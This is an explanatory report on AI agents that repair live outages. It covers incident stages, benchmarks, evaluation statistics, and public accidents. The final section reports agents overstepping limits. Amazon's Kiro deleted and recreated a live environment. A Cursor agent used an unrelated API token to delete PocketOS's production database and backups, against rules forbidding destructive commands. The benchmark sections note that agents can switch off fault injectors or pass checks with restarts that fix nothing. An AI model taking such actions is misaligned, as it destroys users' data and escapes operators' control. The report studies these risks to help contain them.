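# AI agents that repair live outages and hardware faults: the risks and how operators contain them

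## How outages are repaired, and what changes when an agent does it

Online services fail regularly, and the companies that run them keep engineers on duty day and night to repair them. An *incident* is an unplanned fault in a running service that harms users or threatens to. For example, payments fail, a database stops responding, or a cluster of GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) loses a machine to a hardware fault. Site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago, treats incident handling as an engineering problem. Scripts already do much of the routine work, and operators have now added AI agents, programs in which a large language model decides what to do next and calls other software to do it. Some agents only investigate an incident and report what they find, while others carry out the repair, sometimes without asking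 a person first.

### One incident from alert to review

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, gives the example of an online shop that releases a new version of its payment service. The new version stores objects in a cache that has no size limit, so memory fills up. The program pauses more and more often to free memory, payment calls slow down, and the checkout service resends unanswered calls. These retries add traffic, which slows payments further, until the shop misses its target for response time.

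The first step is detection. The payment service has been emitting *telemetry* throughout: metrics such as latency and memory use, logs of single events, and traces that follow one request through many services. A monitoring rule compares a metric with a threshold and raises an alert. *Incident Management Guide*, Google's incident-management primer by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to alert on what customers experience, in this case slow checkouts, because internal readings such as memory use correspond poorly to harm. It makes an exception for hard limits, such as a quota about to run out, because reaching one can take a service from no failures to total failure at once. The alert pages the *on-call engineer*, who is responsible for the response.

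In triage, the engineer judges how serious the problem is and who should deal with it. One fault often sets off alerts in several services, so someone has to recognise that, for example, a checkout alert and a payment alert belong to the same incident. In a large incident at Google, an incident commander coordinates, a communications lead informs everyone affected, and an operations lead works on the fault.

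Diagnosis means guessing at a cause and testing the guess. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its SRE book, recommends recent changes as a place to start, because a working system tends to keep working until something changes, such as its configuration or its load. In the shop's case, the deployment record would show a new payment release shortly before memory use began to climb. If the team has seen a fault before, it may have a *runbook*, a set of written steps for handling that kind of incident.

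*Mitigation* is whatever stops the harm. The engineer could restart the payment processes, which empties the cache and brings latency down until memory fills again. A *drain*, which moves traffic off a machine or group of machines, would help if only some machines ran the new version and the rest had room for the extra traffic. However, *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's practice by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, notes that a drain with little risk on an ordinary day can carry a high risk during a regional peak. Engineers use *blast radius* to mean the share of the system and its users that a wrong action can harm. The best choice here is a *rollback*, a return to the previous version, because it removes the faulty code along with the symptom. *Remediation* includes both mitigation and removing the cause.

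Someone then has to check that the repair worked. In the example, recovery is complete only when response times are back within target and the queues behind the payment service have returned to an acceptable state. A success message from the rollback command shows only that the command ran. Finally, the team writes a postmortem covering what happened, what went well, and what to change so that the outage does not recur. Google insists that postmortems blame nobody, arguing that blame gets in the way of learning. For the shop, the obvious changes would be a limit on the cache and a memory test before release.

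### Why mitigation comes before the cause

Formal accounts often put these stages in a tidier order than responders follow. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that analyse cloud incidents, defines mitigation as a step that engineers take based on an identified root cause. Google's advice for a major outage nearly reverses that order. It tells new engineers to ignore their instinct to find the cause as quickly as possible and instead make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, by diverting traffic, dropping some of it, or switching off subsystems. Google compares this to how pilots learn to fly the aeroplane before troubleshooting.

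Many mitigations work without a diagnosis. Rolling back a bad release, for example, fixes the problem whichever line of code is at fault. Nobody can predict how long a diagnosis will take, and waiting for one can prolong the harm to users. Operators therefore watch *time to mitigate*, the time from the start of an incident until its harm to users stops, at least as closely as the time to a full explanation.

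Mitigating before the fault is understood also carries risks. A restart can erase the evidence of what caused the fault, so Google asks responders to preserve logs as they go. Each mitigation also changes a system that the responder does not yet understand. An experienced engineer takes that risk knowing roughly what could go wrong, and an agent with permission to mitigate takes it too, often on the same incomplete evidence.

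### Scripts, investigating agents and acting agents

Automatic repair is much older than language models. A typical script checks every few seconds whether a process is responding and restarts it after several missed responses. Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across a cluster, repeatedly compares the cluster's actual state with the state its operators have declared and corrects any difference. In each case a person wrote down the condition and the response beforehand, and anyone who reads the rules can see what they will do. In the shop's incident, however, a restart script would restart the payment service every time memory ran out and leave the faulty release in place.

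An investigating agent has read-only access. It queries telemetry, follows up on what it finds, and gives a person an explanation. Google runs one that intercepts alerts, spends about two minutes searching monitoring data, logs, change records and past incidents, and attaches its findings to the alert with links to the source data. Such an agent cannot itself break anything in production, though its explanation can mislead a tired engineer.

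An acting agent can also call tools that change production, such as a restart, a rollback or a drain, so a wrong explanation can lead directly to a wrong change. In a commercial product, the two kinds of agent may differ only by a setting. Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, which it sells to its cloud customers, describes a review mode, in which an administrator approves or denies each proposed action, and an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without approval. Customers choose a mode for each incident response plan, and autonomous is the default. The documentation illustrates autonomous mode with an agent that finds an application running slowly, restarts it, and reports that memory usage is normal again. The shop's engineer would also have seen normal memory usage after restarting the payment service, even though the fault was still there.

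Systems in published research tend to have less power to act than the commercial products. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 gave advice, six investigated with read access, and two could change the system they worked on. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

### How an acting agent works

Birol Yildiz, whose company iLert sells incident-response software, says in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that an automated workflow follows steps somebody laid out, while an agent is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses its own steps.

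Suppose such an agent receives the shop's alert. It reads the telemetry and finds latency and memory rising together, with calls to the payment service at twice their usual rate. The cause could be a rush of customers or a fault that makes other services repeat their calls. To distinguish between these hypotheses, the agent might query the number of separate orders. Orders are flat, so the extra calls must be retries. The agent checks the deployment record, finds the new release, and calls the rollback tool. Then it waits and reads the telemetry again. If latency has not fallen, that counts against the hypothesis, and the agent repeats the process. Google's AI Operator works in this way, and when it cannot find the cause, it *escalates*, meaning it hands the incident to a person.

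Zhao and colleagues write the choice of each step as a formula, simplified here:

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

The next step, d, may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a decision to stop. It depends on the candidate causes (B), the evidence so far (O), the map of service dependencies (G), stored knowledge such as runbooks (K), the available tools (T) and the agent's permissions (P). The symbol π stands for the decision process, which in practice is mostly the language model. If d is an action, it must also belong to the set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision.

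Unlike a script, the loop can handle a case for which nobody wrote a rule. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described one in a 2026 conference talk. On New Year's Eve, one of the models began returning server errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to a crash in the image-processing code, pulled sample requests, and found that each carried exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Claude ran another query and found that these accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created from the same email template, most of them still dormant. It concluded that the incident was fraud. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie admits that he would have filed a bug about the crash and never called the team that deals with account abuse. A runbook for server errors would probably not have led him to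 that team either.

When an agent runs the loop, operators no longer have a list of everything it might do. The sign ~ in the formula means that each step is drawn from possible steps with different probabilities, so the same alert can lead to different repairs on different nights. An operator can still fix the set of permitted actions, but ten permitted actions and five steps allow 100,000 possible sequences, not counting the choice of target and settings for each step. No team can review these one by one as it would review a script.

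The hypothesis also depends on the model's judgement, which impresses Palcuie far less. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess a long prompt for each new word. When that cache fails, requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie showed Claude a graph of this, it said that demand had risen and he should add servers. He had corrected it six or seven times, and although a written instruction fixed this case, he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in others. The shop's retries could mislead an agent in the same way. An agent that makes this mistake and can act on it would add the servers itself rather than just recommend them.

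Scripts remain useful alongside agents. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter Google article with the same title as the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser state that operations already automated successfully by conventional software do not need an AI replacement. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) proposes the same division for data systems, with fixed rules for known failures and agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context.

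### Why operators want agents that act

The most pressing reason is that availability targets leave little time for repairs. Operators usually set these targets as a percentage of time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime across all the month's incidents, and a 99.99% target allows 4.32 minutes.

According to SE Radio's interview with Yildiz, iLert's more disciplined customers acknowledge a page within two minutes, and at 3 a.m. an engineer needs perhaps two more to reach a laptop. With a 99.99% availability target, those four minutes leave 19 seconds of the month's allowed downtime for diagnosis and repair. Diagnosis by hand takes 10 to 45 minutes, so a single hard incident can use up the month's allowance even at 99.9%. iLert wants its agent to finish its diagnosis within the first four minutes, though it sometimes needs ten. These are a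 vendor's figures, and Yildiz concedes that the times for manual work come from conversations with customers and that he cannot measure well how often the agent is right. An AWS architect quoted by InfoQ (2026), who is also promoting a product, says that the manual work routinely takes hours.

This calculation assumes that the whole service is down. For partial failures, Google's *Availability Table* recommends counting the share of operations that fail. If a fault hits one request in ten and traffic is steady, 43 minutes of the fault counts as 4.3 minutes of total outage, so a person has a fair chance of fixing it in time even at 99.99%. The case for letting an agent act alone is therefore strongest for sudden and complete failures, where a wrong action may also do the most damage.

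An agent can save some repair time without being allowed to change anything. In an A/B test at Google, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also credit dashboards that assemble the evidence for each incident with cutting that time by about 44% in the incidents they support, but they describe no A/B test for that figure.

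The second reason is night pages. Palcuie describes engineers on small rotations who wake at 3 a.m. for one fault and at 4.30 for another, then have a meeting at nine. He calls on-call duty "a tax we levy on humans" for systems that need people to keep them running. He hopes agents will take over the obvious rollbacks so that engineers can spend their time preventing whole classes of incident. As of that talk, he did not think agents could take over on-call duty. When asked whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he said no and pointed out that his team was still hiring.

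Software also changes faster than people can follow, largely because AI now writes so much of it. Google is preparing for up to four times as many code changes. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More changes mean more possible causes for each incident, and they make rollback, the standard remedy, less safe. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, a rollback may also remove a security patch or the fix for another bug. Google's answer is to switch off only the faulty feature, or to have AI write and release a targeted fix. Both require a person or an agent to identify the right change quickly.

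Several kinds of organisation now run such agents. Internet companies use them on their own services. Google's AI Operator, for example, repairs minor incidents alone and asks for approval on critical operations. Cloud providers sell them. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available in March, and Microsoft also uses its own product internally, where it reports more than 1,300 agents and 35,000 mitigated incidents. AI developers use them too. Anthropic's on-call agent responds first when the system that tests and releases the company's code breaks down. Specialist vendors such as iLert offer agents to companies that don't want to build their own.

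## Measuring whether an agent is good enough to act

Before letting an agent change production systems, an operator needs to know how often the agent finds the right cause, stops the harm to users, and causes new harm in the process. Researchers have published a good deal on diagnosis and, more recently, a fair amount on mitigation. Figures on the harm agents cause matter most for an agent that acts alone, but they are much harder to find.

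### Why a success rate hides harm

An agent's success rate doesn't measure the harm it does when it fails. Suppose two agents each respond to 100 incidents and mitigate 80, so both have a success rate of 80%. In the remaining 20, one agent gives up and pages the on-call engineer. The other drains healthy machines or rolls back the wrong service, causing a second outage before the engineer arrives.

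An agent can also cause harm during a repair that counts as a success. In the online shop described earlier, an agent might first blame the order database and restart it, which cuts off everyone who is checking out. It then finds the faulty payment release and rolls it back. Anyone who checks only the end state sees a healthy shop and records a success.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much trial and error goes into a success. It has agents repair a live test cluster, with 90 prepared ways of breaking it. Stratus, a research agent that can undo its own changes, averaged 1.88 mitigation attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong. Extra attempts only take time in a test cluster, but in production each one is another change to a system that is already failing.

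An agent can also get the mitigation right and the diagnosis wrong, or the reverse. Stratus, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, mitigated 78.5% of the failures but got both the diagnosis and the mitigation right in only 54.8% of runs. So in nearly a quarter of all runs, it stopped a failure that it had not correctly explained. That isn't always bad, since a rollback doesn't require a full diagnosis. However, Clark and colleagues found that agents often did this by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar action, and a lucky match gives an operator little reason to expect the right action next time. Depending on the agent and model, 11% to 32% of runs with a correct diagnosis still ended without a working mitigation.

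### What the public benchmarks test

Some benchmarks give the agent recorded telemetry from around a failure and test whether it can identify the cause. The agent cannot act on a running system, so these benchmarks don't measure how well it mitigates failures or whether it does harm. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is the best known (RCA stands for root-cause analysis), and *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Other benchmarks, including AIOpsLab (2025), ITBench (2025) and SREGym, run an application on a cluster, break it on purpose, and give the agent tools to repair it.

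| Benchmark | What goes wrong | What the agent can touch | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Simulated faults in a live system, mostly in the application | The live system, through a program that relays every action | Separate scores for detecting, locating, explaining and mitigating the fault |
| ITBench | Simulated faults in a live system, in 36 reliability scenarios | The live system | A diagnosis that matches a map of how the failure spread; for mitigation, a cleared alert |
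| OpenRCA | 335 recorded failures from three systems | Recorded telemetry only | Every requested item correct: component, reason, and start time to within a minute |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | 500 failures caused by injected faults | Telemetry only | The exact set of causes, with a further check on how the fault reached the symptom |
| SREGym | 90 problems, from wrong settings to disk errors, with or without unrelated disturbances | The live cluster, through Kubernetes' command-line tool | For diagnosis, a checklist; for mitigation, live checks that the fault is gone and the service healthy |

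*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks in AIOpsLab, against 41.9% for the best earlier system. The 66.3% is a best-of-five score, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeded one time in five would score 67% on that measure if its attempts were independent. An operator in an outage gets one attempt, or at least bears the consequences of each failed one. On 63 of the tasks, the small model that Yang and colleagues trained succeeded in 42.9% of single attempts, up from 33.7% before training, compared with 41.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

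The often-quoted ITBench result, 13.8% of reliability scenarios resolved, dates from 2025 and describes models that newer ones have since replaced. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that keeps restarting pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) passes 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because a restart clears the alert without fixing the defect. In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, the agent can also find and switch off the software that injects the fault.

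SREGym is an attempt to close these gaps. It hides the fault injector from the agent, and its mitigation check tests whether user requests succeed again and whether the processes behind them are healthy. For diagnosis, a second language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent's explanation names the component where the fault began, identifies details such as a wrong port number, and claims too much or too little. An explanation needs seven out of nine to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, this model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

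Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, alongside Stratus. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a correct diagnosis and a working mitigation in 60.7% of runs. Stratus with Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, managed 27.4%. The researchers then added noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Correct diagnoses fell for every pairing of agent and model. The mitigation rate for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. All the agents tended to focus on the first plausible anomaly. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the noise it was investigating.

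The agents did worst on the 13 problems that had no counterpart in older benchmarks. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 83.3% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 59.0% of the new ones. It got both diagnosis and mitigation right on 63.7% of the older problems and 17.9% of the new ones. In one new problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code had three runs each, and in every run they blamed the application's error handling and did not suggest checking the disk. In another group of problems, services stayed overloaded after the original trigger had gone because clients kept resending requests that had timed out. No agent identified both the overload and the retry settings that sustained it.

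SREGym records success rates, times and the amount of text the model processed. It does not measure the harm an agent causes while it works. An agent that leaves the cluster broken fails the final check, so lasting damage lowers its score, but an agent that takes down a healthy service for five minutes and then restores it can still pass.

OpenRCA covers a narrower task, and scores on it have risen a lot. The top entry on Microsoft's leaderboard, 11.34% for an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from January 2025 and is now outdated. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, has only one entry on its *OpenRCA* page, Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. That listing is weak evidence by itself, but better-documented work reports similar scores. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites a system called RCAFlow that scores between 34% and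 47% on OpenRCA's three datasets, but only between 10% and 16% without its knowledge base.

Gopal and Krishnan's experiment helps explain the gap. They gave GPT-5.2 the same pre-extracted evidence and varied only the instructions. On 78 cases from one deployment of a shop application, it solved 11 with a general five-step troubleshooting procedure. It solved 28 when they added rules about which signals point to which fault, derived from labelled failures in a sister deployment. With rules written from the fault and metric names alone, it solved only 15. Removing the five-step procedure seemed to help, but the difference was not significant after statistical correction. Knowledge of the particular system helped more than general troubleshooting advice. An agent's score on someone else's system may therefore greatly overstate or understate how well it will work with an operator's own telemetry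 and runbooks.

Even these scores somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because the test gives every agent the correct 30-minute window instead of making it find one. Microsoft describes the failures as real-world cases, but *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models reason about outages, traces one of the three datasets to Online Boutique, an open-source sample shop.

OpenRCA 2.0 also checks whether the agent can explain how a fault caused the symptom. Fang and colleagues know which fault produced each failure, so they can trace its effects step by step to the symptom and compare that path with the agent's account. Across 11 models, agents named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They found the exact set of causes in 20.7%. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which uses snapshots of failed systems, describes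 investigations in which the agent correctly named both the component and the cause but scored zero for the evidence it had gathered. An agent that correctly guesses a benchmark's familiar faults may not do as well on other faults.

*ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, is the largest of the recent tests, with 1,079 incidents in an application of 19 services. Traversal, an incident-response company that helped build it, reports that the best models identify the cause about 25% of the time and that models name an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. The company has an interest in showing that general models fall short. Still, other benchmarks should also measure how often models name implausible causes, because an agent may act on a confident but implausible theory, whereas it will page someone if it reports that it can't identify the cause.

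Recent models score between about a fifth and three quarters on the diagnosis benchmarks, depending mostly on how strict the test is and how much the agent knows about the system. Newer models will have raised some of these scores already, but they are less likely to have removed the behaviour that causes the errors. Kim, Yun and Lee (2026) ran five models on all 335 OpenRCA cases and sorted the failures into 12 types. According to Gopal and Krishnan's summary, the most common types appeared in both weaker and stronger models. Better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

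### Evidence from live use

The best production figures, Google's reductions of 10% and about 44% in time to mitigate, come from AI that assisted engineers. In both cases an engineer decided whether to use the AI's output and could reject a bad suggestion, so the figures don't show how often the AI was wrong or what would have happened if it had acted. Product teams have written more than a hundred automated checks for the dashboards behind the 44% figure. They probably started with the failures they understood best, so that figure may not apply to harder incidents.

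Google's AI Operator does act, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report running it across thousands of incidents, but they publish no rate of success or harm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 works and found a similar gap. The evidence was comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations or run repairs in a loop.

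Palcuie, the Anthropic engineer, divides incident response into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme from fighter-pilot training. From first-hand experience, he rates Claude as superhuman at observing, because it queries every metrics source in parallel and reads logs as fast as the disk delivers them. Once, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months pointed Claude at the logs of a crashing service, and it found the file, line number and error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of those logs himself.

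He stops trusting Claude when it has to orient, which means working out what the signals add up to. His main example is the lost cache that Claude kept reading as a rise in demand. He adds that an engineer new to the team would follow Claude's explanation straight away. He sees the same fault when Claude jumps to a single cause in drafting postmortems, and when it searches recent deployments and declares it has found the cause after finding three candidates.

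This is one engineer's experience with one family of models, but it agrees closely with the laboratory results. Clark and colleagues saw agents settle on the first plausible anomaly, and Gopal and Krishnan saw the same in the agent that ships with OpenRCA. Palcuie also complains that many benchmarks pose a packaged problem in a clean prompt, which is nothing like a page at 3 a.m. This criticism is relevant to all the figures above.

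### Testing an agent on the operator's own incidents

An operator can better judge whether an agent is good enough to act on its systems by replaying past incidents. For each incident, it restores the telemetry and change records as they stood when the alert fired, then lets the agent propose an action without carrying it out. The replay has to exclude anything people learned later, including any postmortem in the agent's knowledge base, so that the agent can't look up the answer.

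Somebody then has to establish what the right action was, which takes the most work. Google uses software to reconstruct what responders did from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Simple automatic rules produce "bronze" labels, while "gold" labels have been verified by a human expert. A program generates the intermediate "silver" labels, which Google calibrates against the gold set. Reviewers regularly check a varied sample of incidents to expand the gold set.

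The grades matter because wrong labels distort the result. Suppose an agent chooses correctly in 95% of incidents and 90% of the labels are correct. If the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong choice never matches a wrong label, the agent will match the label only 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90) and look worse than it is. Overrating the agent is more dangerous. This can happen if the labelling program makes the same mistakes as the agent, such as treating every rise in requests as growing demand. Only labels from people who worked out the cause independently can expose these shared mistakes.

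Google gathers many gold labels when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The system suggests which mitigations the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. This saves a lot of tedious work, but a tired engineer at the end of an outage can turn the system's guess into a gold label with one click. Operators who copy the method would benefit from having someone else re-check a sample of the labels.

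Scoring should be exact. Google counts a proposed mitigation as correct only if it matches the label in every parameter, down to the program and version. In the shop's case, "roll back" would be marked wrong unless the agent also named the payment service and the last version without the unlimited cache, because going back too few releases leaves the fault in place and going back too many may remove a security fix. Google reports the results as precision, the share of the agent's actions that were right, and recall, the share of the needed actions that it found. If an agent acts in 120 of 200 replayed incidents, each of which needed one action, and is right in 114, its precision is 95% and its recall 57%. Low precision is worse than low recall for an agent that hands over the cases it doesn't act on, because a handed-over case may wake an engineer but a wrong action can cause an outage.

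Even precision gives every wrong action the same weight. Of the six wrong actions in this example, four might be pointless restarts, one might be a rollback to a version slightly too old, and one might drain the only region that still works. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe no separate label for harm, so an operator should add one by having an engineer who knows the system judge what each action that doesn't match would have done. Some will be good alternatives. The operator should count the harmful ones separately and use that count to decide whether the agent may act.

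A replay can test the agent only up to its first action, because the telemetry recorded after that point comes from a system that received a different repair. To see whether the agent notices that its fix failed, or makes matters worse on a second try, the operator needs to inject faults into a running copy of the service, much as SREGym does on its test cluster.

Operators also have to repeat the test whenever something changes. Google runs its evaluations every night on a rolling set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version of the agent. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and choice of tools, while fixed rules score the final action. When AI Operator gets an incident wrong, the grading model writes a critique and files a bug with a proposed fix. On SREGym, Clark and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi K2.5 in Stratus and left the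 rest of the agent unchanged, and mitigation fell from 78.5% to 40.4%. Few operators would knowingly make a swap that bad, but a vendor may update the model behind a product on its own schedule, and a new model that scores higher on average can still fail on incidents that the old one handled.

Published rankings are no substitute for any of this. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026), an audit of diagnosis benchmarks, reports that the benchmarks' papers explain how to score a case, but only the code determines how to treat crashed runs and which cases to count. Those choices may not suit the operator's service.

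### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent gets through the whole test without one harmful action. What that proves depends on the number of trials. If the agent has a fixed probability p of doing harm in any one incident, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest p that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

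p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 trials without a harmful action, its harm rate is probably below about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound. After 3,000 such trials, the bound falls to about 0.1%. The agent may be far safer than that, but the operator can't tell from the test. One harmful action in 300 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Small tests are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri and Yashwanth gave six models five incidents each and checked every repair by running the patched software, which is a better method than grading a description of the repair. Three models fixed all five. The 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is still 45%, so a model that fails nearly half the time could have achieved the same score.

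Whether a 1% harm rate is good enough depends on the number of incidents and on what a wrong action can break. An agent that handles 1,000 incidents a year at that rate will cause ten extra problems. That may be tolerable if they are needless restarts of a single machine, but not if one of them is a drain of a whole region during peak traffic. A smaller company may never collect enough data to know its agent's harm rate. At 20 incidents a month, collecting 300 takes 15 months and collecting 3,000 takes more than 12 years, and by then both the service and the agent will have changed.

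Some repetition is worthwhile because the same agent can choose differently from one run to the next. Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times for every agent and model. But thirty incidents replayed ten times each are not 300 independent trials. If the agent handles all thirty well every time, the operator has learned a lot about those thirty but little about the next one, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3/30, or 10%. Each type of action also needs its own count, because 290 clean restarts and 10 clean drains justify some trust in the agent's restarts but almost none in its drains.

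### Incidents unlike any in the test

The 3/n rule also assumes that future incidents resemble the ones in the test. This is roughly true of routine faults but often not of the worst outages. SREGym shows how far performance can drop when the type of failure changes. Claude Code got both diagnosis and mitigation right 60.8% of the time on problems from older benchmarks and 28.2% of the time on new types of failure, while Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. These figures measure success, not harm, but an agent that misreads a failure and still has permission to act is likely to do more damage too.

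Even a long test can greatly understate how often an agent does harm if a small share of future incidents are of a new kind. Suppose an agent has passed 3,000 replays without harm, which puts its bound for familiar incidents at 0.1%. If one future incident in twenty is of a kind that never appeared in the replays, and the agent does harm in a fifth of those, they add one harmful action per 100 incidents. The overall rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the bound, and another 3,000 replays of familiar incidents would not reveal this. Both fractions are invented for illustration. No operator knows its own values, so a clean record cannot establish that an agent is good enough to act.

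Frequent releases make this worse, since each new version of a service can fail in ways the previous one could not. Operators can inject faults that have never occurred in their own systems, such as failing disks and retry storms, and see whether the agent acts or calls for help. This widens the test, but only to faults that someone thought to inject.

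## Recorded cases of agents damaging production systems

Operators publish almost nothing about the harm their agents do, so most of the evidence comes from accidents that became public. Three are documented in enough detail to reconstruct: an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, the deletion of a database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, and a similar deletion on the Replit platform in July 2025. All three involved coding agents, which write and run software for developers, rather than agents that respond to outage alerts.

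### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes to a live system, according to Financial Times sources whose claims GeekWire summarises. Kiro's exact task is not public. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes Kiro as working autonomously when it came across an issue. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

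Kiro ran with the permissions of the engineer operating it. Two people normally have to approve its changes, but The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that a human error had given it more access than expected. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the system ran. Engineers often rebuild a test environment this way, but users of a live service have to wait until the rebuild finishes.

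A second person's sign-off could have stopped the deletion, and so could Kiro's default setting. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* cites an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action. Amazon did not say in its published reply whether the engineer had changed that setting. The newspaper's sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours, while Amazon calls it brief and gives no duration.

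Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working and that no customer inquired about the disruption. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder identifies the region as one of two in mainland China. It also quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and reports that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

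The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage overlap more than the dispute suggests. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and by calling AI's involvement a coincidence, it conceded that AI was involved. However, the report of the deletion and the 13-hour figure come from anonymous sources, and Amazon's reply contains no log or timeline to check them against.

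### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

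Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, but it found an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to Railway, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to the whole account. Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a workspace or a single project existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

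A single API call using that token deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups stored on it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Written rules did not stop the agent. Crane says Cursor's standing instructions and his project's rules both prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested. A delay at Railway would have given him time to cancel the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. A Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window applies only to dashboard deletions in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's volume, which was deleted eleven days before the PocketOS accident. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS accident.

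Early reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost because Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings, and he was helping reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. The next day he announced that Railway's chief executive had got the data restored within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, which the API call did not erase.

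The customer recovered the three months of missing records about two days after the agent deleted them. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. PC Gamer mentions only "a more recent backup", so a small amount of data from just before the deletion may still be missing.

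Nobody disputes that the agent made the call, but there is disagreement about who is to blame. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an outdated route into the system. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

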